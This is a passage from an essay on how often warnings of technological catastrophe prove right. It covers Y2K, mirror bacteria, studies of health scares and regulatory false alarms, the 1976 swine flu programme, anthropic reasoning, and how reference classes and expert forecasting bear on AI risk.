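Some systems did fail. In late December 1999 thousands of card terminals in British shops rejected payments because the terminals checked dates a few days ahead and could not handle the year 2000. A ground station that processed data from American spy satellites went down for some hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of the risk that their baby had Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until late May. None of these failures spread far, and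 they were much smaller than the disasters people had feared.

### Places that prepared little

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most of the spending had been unnecessary. Italy, South Korea and Russia had done far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, yet had no more trouble. Several Western governments had expected such severe failures in Russia that they withdrew some diplomatic staff. The pattern was similar within the United States. Only 28% of American schools had their most important systems ready by September 1999, and about 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing. On the first working day of 2000, the federal Small Business Administration received around 40 calls about computer problems, none critical.

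Defenders of the repairs reply that countries that started late still had some protection. Companies such as Microsoft and IBM corrected their products for customers everywhere, so a shop in Milan could benefit from work done in America without knowing it. Late starters could also copy methods that others had tested and concentrate on the systems known to matter. Russia had fewer computers running essential services and more staff who could operate equipment by hand.

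This reply works well for standard software and explains most of the calm among schools and small businesses. It is much weaker for programs that an organisation had written for itself, such as an Italian ministry's payroll system, because American repairs would not have fixed them. If such programs were widely dangerous and organisations had left them alone, staff and the public should have noticed the results in January 2000. The lack of serious trouble suggests that many of the faults were harmless or easy to fix afterwards, although large banks and utilities in these countries had done more work than the national totals imply.

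For many systems, Quiggin preferred to wait and repair whatever broke. That makes sense for a shop whose till prints the wrong year, since someone will see the mistake at once and it costs little to correct. It would have been reckless for a bank with millions of accounts. It also works badly when a program produces wrong but plausible answers, as Sheffield's did for more than four months.

The forecast of general collapse was probably a false alarm, even allowing for the repairs, because countries that left many systems unrepaired came nowhere near collapse. Large organisations that depended on their own old programs probably did avert serious losses, since their engineers had seen those programs fail in tests. Most of the $308 billion went to work that neither conclusion covers, and no one has shown how much of that spending was worthwhile.

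### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances.

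The scientists argued that a mirror bacterium might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise and break down bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and many of the microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also struggle to attack it. If it found enough food, it could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species. Food is the obvious weak point in this argument, because most natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness. The scientists answered that some common nutrients have no handedness, and that certain bacteria can live on them.

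The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 recommended that nobody create them, and that funders refuse to support the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that such organisms would be safe. They did not claim to have proved the danger. They asked for restraint with no end date, whereas the biologists of 1974 had asked for a temporary pause in experiments that laboratories could already do. But the 2024 request came at an earlier stage of the research, when few people had work to give up. One who did was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a lead author, who had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

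If everyone complies, there will be no outbreak, and we won't learn whether the danger was real. No one can test a mirror bacterium without making one, but researchers can test some steps in the argument separately. For example, they can measure how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins, which cannot reproduce. If immune systems handled these proteins well, the first step in the argument would be much weaker.

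In February 2025 scientists discussed the warning at a meeting at Asilomar marking fifty years since the original conference, and in June the Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference on the subject. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. Much of the disagreement since then has been about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that fear of them should not halt research on the molecules. Others would stop before anyone builds a complete mirror ribosome, the machinery that makes a cell's proteins, because building one would remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell.

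In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which publishes the Doomsday Clock, included mirror life among its reasons for concern and noted that governments still had no international plan to deal with it. For now, limits on the research depend mainly on voluntary restraint by scientists and funders, as limits on recombinant DNA research did between July 1974 and the first NIH rules.

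## How often warnings have proved right

Historians write about the ozone layer and the year 2000 problem because those cases are instructive, so a collection of such cases can't show how often warnings are right. To find that out, someone has to list warnings and judge every one, which two research projects have come close to doing. One found that 13 of 31 public health warnings were mistaken. The other examined 88 supposed overreactions by regulators and found the critics right about only four. The two figures measure different things, and neither is a general rate of false alarms.

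### Mazur's 31 health warnings

In the 1970s Edward Lawless led a study of episodes in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. His team found more than 200 since the Second World War and examined 45 in detail, which he described in *Technology and Social Shock* (1977). The team wanted a representative sample but chose the 45 without a strict rule. It left out most occupational hazards, along with routine problems such as transport accidents and industrial fires.

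A generation later the engineer and sociologist Allan Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), went back to 31 of Lawless's cases, all health warnings from 1948 to 1971. They included warnings about fluoridated water, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), Resources for the Future's announcement of a seminar Mazur gave, also lists asbestos, X-rays and the storage of radioactive waste. He chose old cases because scientists had had thirty to fifty years to find out who was right. For each one he recorded who first raised the alarm, what biases its main backers had, and how the news media covered it.

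Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid (58%) and 13 mistaken. Even if Lawless had chosen the cases at random, a sample this small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 74%.

*True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources' review of the book, reports that the valid warnings usually looked different from the start. They more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution. Warnings from scientists working in the conventional way were right more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings that appeared in isolation were also right more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be valid as those that got routine coverage.

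The finding about scientists is partly circular. Mazur used later scientific opinion to decide which warnings were valid, and much of that opinion comes from the same kind of institution that did well in his results. If campaigners noticed a hazard that orthodox scientists kept overlooking, he would have counted the campaigners' warning as mistaken. Thirty years of further research makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

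Mazur's two clues also have exceptions. A reader who trusted them in 1962 would have been inclined to dismiss Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a book about the pesticide DDT that became one of the most influential environmental warnings of the century. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist, and her book closely followed two other scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects.

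### How much a clue is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much a clue should change someone's mind. It is the probability of seeing the clue if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger isn't real. For a scientific source in Mazur's sample:

likelihood ratio = (share of the 18 valid warnings that came from scientists) / (share of the 13 mistaken warnings that came from scientists)

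A ratio of 1 means that the clue is useless, which is roughly what Mazur found for publicity. A high ratio makes the danger more credible. "More than twice as often" sounds like a ratio of about 2, but it compares success rates, and the same phrase is compatible with very different likelihood ratios. Here are two invented ways of dividing the 31 cases:

| | First invented split | Second invented split |
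|---|---|---|
| Warnings from scientists | 11 valid, 1 mistaken | 15 valid, 5 mistaken |
| Warnings from others | 7 valid, 12 mistaken | 3 valid, 8 mistaken |
| Success rates | 92% and 37% | 75% and 27% |
| Likelihood ratio of a scientific source | 7.9 | 2.2 |

Scientists are right more than twice as often as others in both splits, but a scientific source is strong evidence that the danger is real in the first split and fairly weak evidence in the second. The higher ratio, 7.9, would drop to 4.1 if later research overturned just one of the scientists' 11 valid warnings. With so few cases, Mazur's results are a better guide to which clues deserve attention than to how much weight each should get.

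### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The second project grew out of an argument about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a suspected danger before anyone has proved it. Critics say this leads to much needless regulation. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples of such regulation, and found 88. Two of the three updated the work for the European Environment Agency in 2013.

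They used a strict definition of a regulatory false positive. First, regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, so a decision to do more research doesn't count. Second, later evidence must give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took that phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it means a probability of 67% or more. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list their verdict on every case, and the totals are as follows:

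| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy threatened to create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The undecided cases are the largest group. If we set aside the last three kinds of mistaken claim and count only the cases that depend on whether the suspected risk existed, 64 remain, of which 28 are real, 32 undecided and 4 false. The share of false alarms among them could be as low as 6% (4 in 64) if every undecided risk is real, and as high as 56% (36 in 64) if none is.

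Some of the warnings that never led to regulation were clearly false alarms. One linked autism to the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, but large studies found no such link. Health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine throughout, so the people who gave the warning were wrong, but regulators were not. A study of how often warnings are right would have to include this case.

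In three of the four accepted cases, the precautions turned out to be unnecessary for different reasons. In 1977 American regulators required warning labels on saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the process responsible probably doesn't occur in humans. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped approving new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, and later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, to return. The department was right that the disease would return but overestimated the damage, which was much less than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

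### The swine flu programme of 1976

The fourth case is the best documented. In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people.

Officials at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) had several reasons to expect the new flu strain to return. New strains usually appeared in small numbers at the end of one flu season and returned in force the next, and a major epidemic had followed every known new strain. One theory held that dangerous strains returned every sixty or seventy years. Another held that major epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968.

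Hansen and Tickner write that the outbreak fitted the theories of the time perfectly, but an eleven-year cycle would have put the next epidemic in 1979, not the coming winter. Three epidemics also give only two intervals, which is weak evidence for a cycle.

The CDC's director, David Sencer, recommended that the government buy enough vaccine for all 200 million or so Americans, at a cost of about $135 million. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. Counting only money, a perfectly effective vaccine would have paid for itself if the chance of another pandemic like that one was at least 3.5%. If the vaccine prevented only half the losses, the chance would have had to be at least 7%.

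One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, because he was wary of injecting foreign material into 200 million people. The minutes show no real discussion of this. By some accounts, Sencer and a few colleagues considered the idea during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses when massive outbreaks began.

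President Ford met the country's leading flu experts on 24 March. They voted unanimously for mass vaccination, although many felt he had already made up his mind. Soon afterwards, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A trial of six people can't show how a virus will spread through a country, but an American study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The scientists running the programme knew of the British result and went ahead.

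About 40 million people had received the vaccine when reports came in of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that damages the nerves. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disorder affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The CDC suspended the programme, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The federal government had spent over $100 million on vaccination and probably spent about the same amount on more than 4,100 lawsuits.

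Hansen and Tickner say it is not at all obvious that the decision was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. That seems right about making the vaccine but less convincing about injecting it, because officials could have made the doses in the spring and waited for a second outbreak before using them. Waiting might have led to more deaths if the virus had spread as fast as in 1957, but the committee should at least have compared that risk with the risk of side effects.

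### Cox's objection and Wildavsky's verdict

The count of four depends on how Hansen and colleagues sorted the other 84 cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but argued that their criteria label many uncertain risks as real. He wrote that Hansen and colleagues treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. For dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, they took assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the risk was real. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

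Some entries in the published list look questionable. For example, it classes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, although American food regulators regard it as generally safe.

In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and say they have made their judgements transparent so that others can repeat the exercise. They remain confident of the main finding because they examined so many cases. That is a weak defence, since a large number of cases evens out random mistakes but not a bias in the criteria. Still, Cox's objection casts more doubt on the 28 real risks than on the four false alarms, because a risk that nobody has properly demonstrated is undecided, and counts as a false alarm only if there is good evidence that it is absent.

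The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *But Is It True?* (1995), where he judged most of the environmental and health scares he examined to be unfounded or greatly exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner trace seven of their 88 cases to him but accept none as a false positive. They class five as real risks: acid rain, DDT, global warming, and the chemical contamination of two American communities, Love Canal and Times Beach.

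The mechanism behind the acid rain warnings was real, but people looking at similar facts disagreed about the scale of the harm. Wildavsky held that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. A 1996 federal assessment found that most forests were not known to have suffered, but that acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states. Hansen and Tickner count this as a real risk because harm occurred somewhere. Someone who had heard warnings of dying forests across the country could reasonably call those warnings exaggerated.

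Advocates disagree even more sharply about the same cases. The largest single source of the 88 is *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. Hansen and Tickner cite it for 28 cases, all of which the Council considered unfounded. The Council's *Five Decades of Health Panics Surveyed by Science Group* (2004) says such panics are "almost never based on good scientific evidence". Hansen and Tickner accepted two of the 28 as false positives. The gap has more to do with what each side counts as a false alarm than with new facts about cases such as hair dye or electric blankets.

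### Why 13 of 31 and 4 of 88 do not conflict

By Mazur's count, 13 of 31 health warnings that became public controversies, or 42%, were mistaken. The figure of 4 in 88, or 5%, is the share of cases that critics had already called overreactions in which regulators acted against a risk that good evidence later ruled out. Both figures could be correct, because they measure different things.

The denominator of the second figure depends on what critics chose to complain about. If they had also complained about a hundred regulations against real risks, the share of false positives would have fallen from 4 in 88 (5%) to 4 in 188 (2%), although regulators had done nothing differently. If they had complained only about the four cases accepted as false positives, the share would have been 100%. So the 5% measures how often these critics were right by Hansen and Tickner's standard, and is only weak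 evidence of how often regulators or scientists raise false alarms.

For the same reason, the 88 cases can't support another of their conclusions, that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Comparing the two would require a list of precautions and a list of neglected dangers, each compiled without knowing how the cases turned out. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, contained only neglected dangers. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable, but that doesn't show how many such cases exist.

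Mazur's sample is better because Lawless collected the cases without regard to outcome, but it still leaves out every warning that never reached the news. A review of Mazur's book in the library journal *Choice* pointed out that nobody had done a comparable study of ignored warnings that later proved true. Leaded petrol is a well-known example, but relying on well-known examples again means relying on cases that historians selected.

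Tornado warnings can be checked against outcomes because the US weather service records every warning it issues and every confirmed tornado. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a study of how the public responds to tornado warnings, reports that about 75% of American warnings are false alarms. Forecasters warn of roughly seven in ten confirmed tornadoes. If each warning covers at most one tornado, then for every 100 tornadoes there are about 70 hits, 30 misses and 210 false alarms. Nobody can calculate these numbers for warnings about technology, because nobody has a complete list of the warnings or of the dangers.

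### How far these samples are from global catastrophe

Most of the 88 cases concern particular chemicals, foods, drugs or polluted places, and none involves a claim that a technology would kill most of humanity. The closest in scale are ozone depletion, global warming and swine flu. Hansen and Tickner class the first two as real and the third as a false positive. Three cases are too few to estimate how often warnings on that scale prove right. Two of the four accepted false positives, swine flu and corn blight, were also outbreaks of disease rather than dangers from a new technology.

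Health warnings are also much easier to check than warnings of global catastrophe. Millions of people use a sweetener or a drug while others don't, so researchers can compare the two groups for decades and correct an early mistake. Mazur's method depends on having that time. Someone who has to decide about a possible global catastrophe in 2026 can't wait until 2056 for scientists to agree, and because the risk is global, there is no unexposed group for comparison.

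Mazur's clues are also hard to apply to AI. The AI warnings of 2026 partly fit his profile of a valid warning, since many came from working researchers, and Chan and colleagues set out their argument in a research paper. But the warnings appeared within weeks of one another, when the news was already full of alarm about AI, which in his sample was a sign that a warning was less likely to be valid. We would need to know how strong each clue is for this kind of danger to combine them, and Mazur measured them only on health scares.

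## The argument that predicted catastrophes never happen

Studies of sweeteners and vaccines say little about global catastrophe, so critics of the AI warnings usually appeal to a different record. People have predicted for more than a century that technology would destroy civilisation, and civilisation is still here. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People have predicted many technological catastrophes that would end civilisation.
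2. None of those catastrophes happened.
3. The AI warnings belong to the same class as those predictions.
4. So the AI warnings deserve little credence.

This is a reasonable way to argue. Someone who has heard thirty false fire alarms in a building is right to doubt the next one. How well the argument works for AI depends on what the old predictions claimed, how much people can learn from having survived, and which past cases AI resembles.

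### The record as critics present it

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) answered the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade by listing failed predictions of war. Shortly after the Second World War, the diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that he did not believe anyone could prevent it. Mueller writes that today's alarmists are more cagey, since they can claim to have been "90 percent right" if humanity is still alive in ten years.

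Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, draws on a wider range of dangers. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds against human survival at three to one, and Ehrlich forecast famines in 1968. S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, predicted in 1970 that 75% of animal species would be extinct by 2000. Bailey concludes that people should be skeptical of fears about AI.

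In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Miron adds a 1946 warning from Albert Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. But four of Miron's other examples are people who thought a technology would hardly matter: Ken Olsen on home computers, Clifford Stoll and Paul Krugman on the internet, and Steve Ballmer on the iPhone. If anything, their mistakes are a reason to take AI more seriously.

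Palladium's essay is about why such predictions keep recurring. The answer matters because if people would predict doom whether or not a danger was real, the existence of a warning would be almost worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The reasons behind the warning could still be good.

The essay's own history, however, suggests that technological change does not always make people fear the end of the world. The essay finds no popular predictions of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution. In the later nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end, but the public took little notice. Fear of a technological apocalypse became popular only after the First World War, when people reasoned correctly that weapons would keep getting more destructive, though few said which weapon would do the damage.

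Informal searches have found no serious example to support the venture capitalist Sarah Guo's claim that people once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. The searches may have missed an obscure pamphlet, but they make it unlikely that many scientists of the time expected trains or electricity to cause human extinction. People did fear local harm from both. Victorian doctors worried that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and cause "railway madness". New Yorkers, with good reason, demanded that companies bury their electric cables after an overhead wire killed a lineman, John Feeks, in 1889.

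### What the forecasters claimed

Critics tend to quote the old predictions as if they were all alike. These are seven of the most relevant:

| Who and when | Background | Claim | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley Baldwin, 1932 | Politician | The next war will wipe out European civilisation | Conditional on war |
| H. G. Wells, 1945 | Novelist | The end of life is close and nobody can avoid it | Unconditional |
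| Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, 1946 | Mostly physicists | Atomic bombs will destroy civilisation if war breaks out | Conditional on war |
| Bertrand Russell, 1963 | Mathematician and philosopher | The odds are three to one against human survival to 2000 | Probability |
| Hans Morgenthau, 1979 | Political scientist | A strategic nuclear war is coming | Unconditional |
| Jonathan Schell, 1982 | Journalist | Humanity must soon choose between extinction and abolishing nuclear weapons | Conditional on that choice |
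| Colin Campbell, 2002 | Petroleum geologist | Oil production will peak around 2022, with extinction "possibly" among the results | Dated forecast of the peak only |

Wells and Morgenthau made the only unconditional forecasts of disaster, and neither had technical knowledge of weapons. Wells, who was dying, blamed a change in the universe. Morgenthau based his forecast on his view of international politics, in which he was an expert, and the forecast was wrong.

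The atomic scientists, who included Szilard and Bethe, knew more about bombs than anyone else on the list. Miron quotes their warning that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", but leaves out their condition that war break out first. They also said that the combatants in such a war would use atomic bombs. Taken literally, that prediction failed four years later in the Korean War. They presumably meant a war between great powers that both had the bomb, which has not happened.

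Baldwin's prediction is a better example for the critics. The war he feared came in 1939 and killed tens of millions of people, but European civilisation survived. Campbell was wrong too, since the world produced more oil in 2024 than in 2022, but he mentioned extinction only as a possibility.

In one of its examples, CSIS's commentary mocks a pundit for saying in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, when Covid-19 killed 7 million. That figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer than the commentary suggests.

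### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If a nuclear war has the same chance p of starting each year, the chance of none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 80 years, this gives:

| Risk per year | Chance of no nuclear war in 80 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 99% |

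A long run without disaster can be strong evidence against a very large risk but only weak evidence against a smaller one that is still serious. Eighty years without nuclear war are about 27 times more probable if the yearly risk is 1% than if it is 5%, so they are strong evidence against a 5% risk. They are only about twice as probable at 0.1% as at 1%, so they are weak evidence against a 1% risk. Yet a 1% risk each year would make nuclear war more likely than not over the next century.

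The real risk has varied, and was surely much higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in the 1990s. Historians can learn from such near misses as well as from the number of wars that occurred. The calculation also concerns war, which would not necessarily lead to extinction. Even so, it shows that a danger can be real without the harm ever occurring. This helps explain an oddity in CSIS's commentary, which dismisses a long list of imminent catastrophes but accepts that global nuclear war was a "real existential threat".

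Russell's odds of three to one against survival mean a 75% chance of extinction by 2000. Suppose an onlooker in 1963 thought that Russell's figure and a critic's figure of 10% were equally likely to be right. Humanity's chance of surviving to 2000 was 25% if Russell was right and 90% if the critic was. Since humanity survived, the onlooker's confidence in Russell's figure should have fallen from 50% to about 22% by 2000.

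The absence of any nuclear war counts against Russell more strongly. His odds required nuclear war to be both likely to start and likely to kill everyone. If half of all nuclear wars would have killed everyone, his odds imply only about a 6% chance of no nuclear war by 2000. His estimate of the danger was probably much too high. He offered it "speaking as a mathematician", but mathematics gave him no special insight into how governments would behave.

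Mueller is right that almost no outcome can refute a single forecast of 10%, but a large group of such forecasts can be refuted. If thirty independent warnings had each given catastrophe a 10% chance, the probability that none would come true would be about 4%. The critics would therefore have a strong case if they could list thirty warnings of extinction from knowledgeable people, each about a different danger. But most of Mueller's examples concern war between great powers, and nearly all of those forecasts failed because of the same long peace.

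He also endorses a New York Times editorial that argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", and he gives the peaceful end of the Cold War as an example. Governments have cut the world's nuclear arsenals from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. But if restraint prevented a nuclear war, the warnings were not false alarms, and the same history is a reason to restrain AI.

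### What survivors can learn from surviving

Some people reply that survival is no evidence at all. If an earlier catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so survivors will always find that no such catastrophe has happened. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, uses this reasoning to argue that doomsday preachers may, for all we know, be very good at predicting catastrophe.

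The idea comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who were mainly concerned with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance of an eruption in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among the possible histories that contain survivors, the share with an eruption in the past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this share is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The true chance of an eruption was 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The three concluded that nobody should trust estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

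Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation starts with a known value of P and works out what survivors would find in their past, whereas real survivors know their past and want to estimate P. Their long survival is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, which lowers the estimate. But survivors also probably see fewer eruptions than P alone would lead them to expect, which raises it. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency over a long record is a fair guide to the true rate.

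He compares this to a man who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. A dog watching him sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but this time it stays silent. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence, because the chance of silence depends only on how many heads there were. In the same way, once people have counted past eruptions, the fact that none was fatal does not change their estimate of how often eruptions occur.

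A defender of the anthropic shadow can object that the man would have been there to hear a bark, whereas nobody on Earth could look back on an eruption that had wiped out humanity. Thomas therefore imagines a Martian who studies Earth from safety and would have survived to see such an eruption. She can estimate the risk of eruptions from Earth's record in the ordinary way. An Earthling who knows the same history has the same evidence, so he should reach the same estimate, even though he could not have observed a fatal eruption.

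A reader commenting on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about the paper, gives a numerical example of this. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. If survival were uninformative, it would stay at 50%. Another reader found that adding a second inhabited planet, along with one disputed way of reasoning about one's own place among all observers, raises that probability only to about 38%. According to the first reader, keeping it at 50% would require a rule for such reasoning that nobody seems to endorse.

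Thomas's argument is the stronger one, so critics may count survival as evidence. Even if he were wrong, the anthropic shadow would matter little for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them. But survival is evidence only about dangers that people have faced. During those eighty years, nobody had built an AI that could kill everyone, so surviving them is almost no direct evidence of how dangerous one would be. Thomas himself notes that we have little evidence to use when a catastrophe would come from a hypothetical new technology.

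### Choosing the reference class

To apply the record to AI, critics have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases they group it with. They can then use the base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a given way. That rate depends heavily on which class they choose.

None of the seven predicted apocalypses in the table happened, but seven is a small sample. Even if the predictions were independent, a true catastrophe rate of 35% would produce none in seven about one time in twenty. Critics can enlarge the sample by adding Ehrlich's famines and grey goo, and each addition strengthens their statistical case. But they should also add warnings that proved right on a smaller scale, such as those about the atomic bomb and the ozone layer, which Mueller and Bailey leave out.

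If we instead group AI with new weapons, history suggests that serious harm is likely and extinction is not. People usually use powerful new weapons, often quickly, and none has yet ended civilisation. Armies used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and it killed roughly 90,000 people during the First World War. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test. But the comparison fits less well with the many AI warnings about systems that act against their operators' wishes, because a bomb does nothing until someone decides to drop it.

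A third class consists of species that met a more capable competitor. *New Scientist*'s *Facing ai extinction* (2023) points out that humans used their intelligence to outcompete other species for resources, which led to many extinctions, and that AI might do the same to humans. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter*, admits that overconfident predictions about AI are as old as the field, but thinks the emergence of an intelligence that could marginalise humanity is as plausible as human evolution.

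This class has no single base rate either. Australia and the Americas lost most of their large mammals after people arrived, although changes in climate may have contributed. But fewer than 2% of the world's mammal species are known to have died out since 1500. Someone could therefore choose a figure below 2% or above 50%, depending on which animals they think humans would resemble. The comparison also leaves out the important fact that no other species designed its human competitors or could test them first.

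A good reference class groups cases by something that affects the outcome. Predicted apocalypses are grouped by the fact that someone predicted them, which doesn't affect whether a machine can escape human control. Greater capability does affect it, so the comparison with other species is more relevant, but people's power to design and restrict AI also matters. No past case combines the two. The failures on Mueller's list are a good reason to demand a mechanism before believing a warning, but they give little reason to ignore a mechanism once someone has supplied it.

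Different choices of reference class may partly explain why forecasts of AI catastrophe vary so much. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a larger group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The two forecasts cover different events and deadlines, but the gap is still very wide. In a recent book that the newspaper quotes, the philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that predictions vary because "we are clueless", yet she thinks the lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Cluelessness alone doesn't support the lower figures, so she would need to say which past cases AI resembles and why.

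## The forecasting record of experts, and of those who forecast AI

People who disagree about which past cases AI resembles can instead check how accurate forecasters have been. Psychologists have studied when experts deserve trust, and several groups have recently compared predictions about AI with what happened. The results help in judging forecasts of AI's future abilities but are much less useful for judging forecasts of catastrophe.

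### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman is known for exposing errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and nurses who judged well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They trust an expert's intuition only when the situation is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

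Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests did, because infected babies show early signs and a nurse soon finds out whether she was right. Stock traders fail the first condition, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Feedback can also mislead. One physician in the early twentieth century correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

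An unprecedented catastrophe has no earlier cases to learn from, so forecasters don't know which signs come first and haven't had the chance to guess, be corrected and improve. Their confidence doesn't make up for this, because people's confidence often depends on how consistent their evidence is, even when the evidence is weak. For example, a researcher who hears the same argument from ten colleagues may feel surer without having learned anything new.

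Experts are often skilled at only part of their job. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. An AI researcher may be very good at predicting whether a training method will work, because they see the results within weeks, but have no special skill at predicting whether AI will escape human control within ten years. This limit applies equally to Etzioni's reassurance and Hubinger's alarm.

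But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. Konopinski and his colleagues had never seen an atmosphere catch fire either, but their conclusion deserved trust because other physicists could check the calculation. A researcher's gut feeling about extinction should carry little weight, though the researcher may still have good reasons for it.

### Political forecasts and superforecasters

The best-known test of expert forecasting is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock asked 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on political and economic trends to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, then compared their forecasts with what happened. On average, their forecasts were barely better than assigning every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends.

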